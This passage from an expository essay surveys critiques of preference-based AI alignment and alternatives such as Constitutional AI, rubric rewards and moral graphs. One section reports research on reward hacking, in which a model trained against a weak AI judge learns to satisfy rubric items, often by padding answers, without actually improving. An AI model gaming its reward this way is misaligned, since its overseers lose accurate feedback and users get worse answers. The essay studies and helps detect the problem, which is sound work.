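
Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its job. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They give a provisional account of what that involves:

- A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference in one situation carries over to another.
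- When someone faces a hard choice between options they can't rank, it helps them understand the choice and leaves the decision to them.
- It respects the person's values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people and may refuse to help harm them.

Under these standards, the assistant could not soothe Alice's worries about her health to make her easier to satisfy. It would probably remind her of the earlier request and ask whether she had changed her mind. If she insisted, the ideal of a good assistant wouldn't settle what to do, because respecting her autonomy would favour ordering the food, while putting her values ahead of her requests might favour refusing.

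Critics may call this paternalism. Preferences are appealing partly because they make each person the judge of their own life. An adult who wants fast food isn't necessarily making a mistake, and a company that overrides such preferences in the name of people's "deeper" values may be imposing its own.

But role norms can forbid paternalism. Under the norm of informed consent, a doctor explains the risks and then respects a competent patient's refusal of treatment. An assistant's norm could be to remind Alice once and then place the order. Her preference would decide the matter because the norm gives people the final say over choices that mainly affect themselves. Aiming to satisfy preferences doesn't avoid the problem, since Alice had asked the assistant to overrule her later requests. Whatever it does, it must override one of her preferences.

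The charge of paternalism therefore applies more to particular norms than to norms in general. It is strongest when a company alone writes the norms, because users then have no protection if the company decides it knows what is good for them.

### Agreeing on the norms

Harsanyi also supplied the best-known formal argument for adding up preferences, in a theorem of 1955. Applied to AI, it assumes that the system and every person satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever every person does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

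U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, by imagining someone who must choose without knowing whose life they will live and who thinks every life is equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are complete or that their utilities can be compared without a further moral judgement. They also think the project would fail in practice. Working out the best outcome for everyone is computationally intractable, and companies answer to investors and governments, so they have little incentive to serve everyone impartially.

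One alternative to using preferences as the target is contractualism, the view that norms get their authority from fair agreement among the people they affect. Such an agreement may give some people more say than others. It could let copyright holders veto a model that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy the model. When annotators judge whether an answer is harmful, the agreement could give more weight to those the harm would affect, who also tend to know more about it.

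But finding out what people would agree to requires collecting and combining their judgements, which brings back the problems of combining preferences. Someone must decide who takes part, which proposals to consider, and how to proceed when people disagree. Requiring everyone's consent is also a way of combining judgements, and it favours whatever happens if people fail to agree.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three replies. Developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, without negotiating each one. If a system has little effect on outsiders, groups that disagree can each run their own. Finally, people will find it easier to agree on some principles than to rank every possible outcome.

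The third reply is the strongest. Drivers with very different values can all accept that cars should stop at red lights. But a principle as broad as "avoid harm" may win agreement only because people interpret it differently. Someone still has to predict hypothetical agreement from real judgements, which gives them power. Separate systems work for matters such as writing style, but not for code that could damage somebody else's computer.

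Contractualism therefore still faces the problems of social choice, but it changes what people are asked to judge. Annotators who compare two answers may never see the rule that their choices produce. Under contractualism, people judge a public rule and can demand reasons for it, so their judgements are evidence about which norms people can justify to one another.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues share much of this critique, and Zhi-Xuan was a core contributor to their paper. They also criticise developers who write values down as plain text, and they want to align institutions as well as AI systems. For instance, a platform can reduce a user's wish for meaningful connection to daily active users, and the market can reduce it to quarterly revenue. A system that did exactly what its operator wanted could then still fail the user.

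They argue that both preferences and plain text let in too much. A preference dataset can't distinguish a value from an addiction or social pressure, and a written list of values may fill up with political slogans. A thick model of value would restrict what counts as a value or norm. They describe four ways of doing this:

- **Subject.** Count only what is part of living well, and exclude means to other ends, such as acquiring wealth.
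- **Practice.** Count a norm only if a community actually accepts it or uses it to cooperate.
- **Fitness.** Look for considerations that prove beneficial across many people and situations, as honesty tends to.
- **Improvement.** Accept a new value if it corrects an older one or resolves a conflict. Respect for the listener, for example, can explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't.

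The fourth also lets a model represent moral progress. A preference model can record that a society stopped accepting slavery, but it can't represent the change as an improvement.

Edelman and colleagues compare these restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what people say with it. The comparison is a little generous, because the restrictions would exclude the value of someone who regards building a fortune as the point of their life, and that limits content as well as form. The researchers acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. The case against treating every recorded preference as a value is therefore stronger than the evidence for thick models as a replacement.

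In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how 94 papers on value alignment use the word "values". They found that 79% didn't define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation. They classed the account of values as thin in 66% of the papers and thick in only 3%.

The figure for preferences is more reliable than the one for thickness, because annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time on whether its account was thin or thick. All 94 papers cited at least one of four influential works on training models with human preferences, so a high share were likely to rely on preferences. The review supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description of the RLHF literature, but it doesn't measure alignment research as a whole.

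As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want better models of reasoning and norms tailored to each system's role, while Smart and colleagues turn to anthropology, which studies what people value in particular communities. Following the anthropologist David Graeber, Smart and colleagues treat value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms that their society recognises. They also use "thick" differently, to mean an account tied to a social setting, as in Clifford Geertz's ethnography, and not just a concept that both describes and evaluates.

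Their approach would help a developer notice that "respect" requires different behaviour in different communities. It would help less when two communities use the same model and want opposite things from it, which is the problem negotiated norms are meant to solve.

### Evidence that can survive the criticism

The arguments differ in how much they damage each use of preferences.

| Argument | Preferences as evidence | Preferences as the goal |
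|---|---|---|
| Choices also reflect beliefs and duties. | Usable if the developer knows what annotators believed and what they were asked | Defeated if the aim is people's welfare |
| Preferences leave out reasons. | Weaker for new cases | Defeated where satisfying a preference no longer serves the reason for it |
| Preferences change without any influence from the system. | Still good evidence about the time when people gave them | Incomplete, because something else must decide which ones count |
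| The system influences preferences. | Badly damaged, because the system helps to produce the evidence | Defeated unless other norms say which influence is acceptable |
| Some preferences are cruel or unjust. | Still good evidence of what people want | Defeated without a moral limit |

Harsanyi's informed preferences solve much of the problem in the first row, and his exclusion of antisocial preferences deals with the problem in the last. Both solutions rely on standards that don't come from preferences. A developer can therefore keep collecting comparisons without accepting preferentism, as long as something other than preferences determines what the comparisons are evidence of.

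A system's influence on its users' preferences is the hardest problem to repair, because it can spoil the preference data without leaving any sign in them. Comparing users with similar people who haven't used the system is a partial check, since it approximates how the users' preferences would have developed without it. A difference between the groups would suggest that the system had changed what people want, but it wouldn't show whether the change was for the worse, like Bob's conspiracy theories, or for the better, like his exercise classes.

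## Training on written standards instead of raw preferences

A developer can write down what counts as a good answer instead of inferring it from preferences. The written standard may be a list of principles, a checklist for a single prompt, or a record of the values that people try to live by. A judge, usually another language model, applies the standard to the model's answers, and training uses its verdicts in place of an annotator's bare choice.

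### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out the first of these methods at Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so they wrote short principles. One principle favours the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The method first has a model correct its own answers, and then follows the usual steps of RLHF:

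1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful content, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 principles at random and tell the model to criticise its answer in that light. In the wifi example, the model had recommended a hacking app, and it now notes that using one would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites its answer. It goes through steps 2 and 3 four times for each prompt.
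4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model reads them with a randomly drawn principle and gives a probability that each is the better one.
6. A preference model learns from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well on it.

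The principles therefore replaced only half of the human feedback, since people's choices still defined helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of harm. It also hardly ever evaded sensitive questions. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer explanation over evasion when two answers were equally harmless. The annotators who supplied the older model's training data had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from replacing people with an AI judge.

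A written principle is also easier to change than a dataset of human labels, because changing the labels means collecting new ones. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the model became harsh and added stock reassurances to its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, although they didn't measure this.

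### How principles become a score

The preference model's training data does not record which principle produced each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information hidden context, and training averages over principles much as it averages over annotators. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, ten of the 16 principles favour one kind of answer with 90% probability and the other six favour its rival with 90% probability. The average is 60%, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. Many of the 16 principles express a general concern about harm in slightly different words, so that concern has more weight in the average than a more specific one.

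The size of the gaps also depends on whether the AI judge's probabilities are limited, which the constitution doesn't specify. When the judge reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and a model trained on them gave extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by clamping every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under Bradley–Terry, this limits the gap implied by any single label to 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a label of 99%.

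The model's written criticisms may not explain its revisions. Some criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores.

### Rubrics

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. A rubric is usually a checklist for one prompt, and a judge marks each item as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

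reward = total weight of the items the answer meets / total weight of all items.

One of their rubrics concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It gives credit for applying the dosing formula, recommending a safe first dose, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the acidity at first. Working from a reference answer, language models wrote 7 to 20 such items for each prompt and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

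The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge checked each rubric item separately and the formula combined the results. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did best overall, although it doesn't use the explicit formula that makes a rubric easy to check.

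The next table comes from another experiment with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The researchers trained on about 3,500 prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric methods in the table used the single overall rating.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
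| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain over the plain rating seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. Using a judge with that answer and no rubric worked almost as well as the weakest rubric method. HealthBench grades answers by rubric, which may favour models trained that way, but rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to the plain rating. The study didn't compare rubric training with any method that used a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so it doesn't show that rubrics work better than standard RLHF.

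### Two answers with the same total

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn, and a developer uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to their four labels.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cooling the burn under running water | 1.0 (essential) | Met | Not met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 0.7 (important) | Not met | Met |
| Mentions how long healing takes | 0.3 (optional) | Not met | Met |
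| Avoids recommending butter | 0.9 (pitfall) | Met | Met |
| Total | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both answers get a reward of 0.66, although B leaves out the essential step. Raising the weight of important items from 0.7 to 0.8 puts B ahead, 2.0 to 1.9, and lowering it to 0.6 puts A ahead, 1.9 to 1.8. The same four weights apply to every prompt, so either change could also reverse the order of answers to thousands of other questions.

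The right weights are hard to determine. In one test, Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, and the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. These labels therefore had no measurable benefit, though the result doesn't show that importance is irrelevant.

*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) gives hard rules and general principles separate weights, but still adds up the weighted scores. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, an answer that makes a listed error loses its credit for both the positive items and the final answer. This veto avoids part of the weighted-sum problem, because no number of good features can make up for the error. It would separate A from B only if the developer also listed the failure to mention cooling as an error.

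### Learning to satisfy the checklist

Even with sensible weights, a model can learn to earn a higher score without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong AI judge. They then had three stronger models from different companies grade the same answers.

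The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the items the model had just begun to receive credit for. The share that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a third of all errors, an item required several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them.

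The researchers also found a warning sign that takes little compute to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. While this difference shrinks, the model is still learning the rubric. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the checking models' scores peaked, even though the training reward kept rising.

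A better judge can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. Three checking models compared the original model with the one that had medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

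Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the way the rubrics are weighted may explain this result. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, and a model can meet many of the inclusion items by writing more. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers trained each version only once. The judgements made without rubrics also came from AI models, so the result doesn't show directly what patients or doctors would prefer.

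### Asking people which values are wiser

In both methods, the people affected by the model had no part in writing the standard. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to build one from the public's own values. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The process has four steps:

1. A participant picks one of three difficult prompts. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. The others concern a boy who won't do his homework and the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021.
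2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what an assistant should consider in its reply, and then asks about the participant's own choices. It turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to when acting on that value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the character became wiser.
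4. If most participants who judge a story agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation. The result is called a moral graph.

A values card leaves out purely practical considerations. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it suits an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open doesn't. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the other, or balance the other against something else.

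Participants took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. To find the leading values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. On the abortion prompt, the value that women with relevant experience expressed most often rose in this ranking as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers see the ranking as a way to recognise expertise without choosing experts beforehand, though they report this rise for only one value.

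Each participant also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. The researchers compared the process with collective constitutional AI, in which people submit statements and vote on them. Participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy. Some of the statements from collective constitutional AI, such as that the AI should be fun or that it should always do the right thing, give a judge little help in choosing between two answers.

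These ratings show that people accepted the process, but not that the winning values are wise. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could test for it by showing other participants a story in which the character moves between the same two values in the opposite direction. PageRank also assumes something close to transitivity, because if B is judged wiser than A and C wiser than B, it counts the first judgement in C's favour.

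They left training to later work but sketched two ways to do it. People or an AI judge could rate how well each answer follows the leading value for the situation. Alternatively, a developer could write one answer for each value, rank the answers by the values' positions in the graph, and fit a reward model to the resulting pairs.

### What developers use now

Lambert says that in early 2023, RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, he describes RLHF as just one part of post-training, but says that it and related methods are core stages that developers can't easily do without. He also covers constitutional AI, rubrics and model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave).

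The newer methods are mostly used alongside the older ones. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), argues that rubric rewards add to rewards that a program can verify and don't merely replace them. It cites work in which using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. A rubric can also penalise faulty reasoning in a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer.

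Lambert notes that large companies often keep their most advanced research hidden, so outsiders can't easily know how much a commercial model still depends on human comparisons. For the same reason, they can't tell from a published specification how the developer uses it. The developer could use it to guide an AI judge, as in the last steps of constitutional AI, to guide the writing of example answers, as in the first steps, or to instruct human annotators. The developer could also not use it directly in training, and publish it only as a statement of how the model should behave. In any of these cases, users can compare the model's behaviour with the document, but they can't tell whether a failure comes from the text or from the training.

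### Who writes the standard and settles its conflicts

| Method | Who writes the standard | How conflicts are settled |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Researchers | A random draw picks the principle for each comparison, and the preference model averages the results. |
| Rubrics | Language models, working from reference answers, or people such as physicians | Fixed weights or the judge's overall impression |
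| Moral graph | Members of the public, with a language model as interviewer | Participants judge which value is wiser in each situation. |

Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in an ad hoc way for research, and that a larger group of stakeholders should develop them in future. Even then, someone has to decide how much each principle counts. If one principle favours frankness and another favours kindness, drawing principles at random gives the two equal weight in every situation, which may not be what anyone intended.

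The moral graph handles conflicts between values more carefully. Two values may apply to different situations, or participants may find a third that balances them. In about 4% of cases neither solution worked, so the researchers made no recommendation and left the choice to the model. They expect some disputes to be power struggles that no wiser value can resolve. For these they suggest separate personalised models or a vote, but both bring back the problems of combining preferences.

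Edelman and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the moral graph, count constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec among the plain-text approaches they criticise. They warn that an AI moderator working from such a text could ban members of a minority for using a slur the group has reclaimed. A developer could add to the text that the rule against slurs is meant to protect people from abuse. That would help in this case, but someone would still have to interpret that reason in other cases.

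### Which objections a written standard answers

Written standards best address the complaint that preferences leave out reasons. In the burn example, a developer can see that only A earned credit for cooling and only B for explaining when to see a doctor, whereas a choice between them would record neither. If the annotators couldn't rank the two answers, the developer could leave them unranked and keep the items as separate scores.

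A checklist also gives scores a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. An answer that meets no items scores 0 and one that meets them all scores 1, so a developer can set a minimum score. But a score of 0.8 on an easy checklist may indicate a worse answer than 0.6 on a demanding one.

Other objections apply in a new form. Using an AI judge avoids careless annotators, but the judge can misread an item or give inconsistent verdicts. People who disagree now dispute what the standard should include, instead of giving conflicting labels.

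Critics can fairly object that these methods still reduce principles to a scalar. Constitutional AI trains a preference model that gives each answer one score, and rubric-based methods either add up the scores for each item or use a single overall rating from a judge. Whatever rule the developer uses to combine the principles or rubric items, the result is still limited by what a single number can express.

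Defenders can reply that people can inspect and dispute a written standard even when training reduces it to one number. Bai and colleagues argue that every deployed system follows some principles, whether or not its developer states them, and that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels. A doctor who thinks the burn rubric undervalues cooling can point to the weight it assigns and propose a different one, but could not do this with a reward model fitted to raw choices.

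The study of rubric hacking is the best support for this reply. Because the 12,956 rubric items were written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could sort them by what they rewarded and find the imbalance. But they only knew that the imbalance might matter because judges without the rubric had preferred the original model's answers. Developers can read a rubric to see what it rewards, but they may still need overall comparisons, preferably by people, to find out what it omits.
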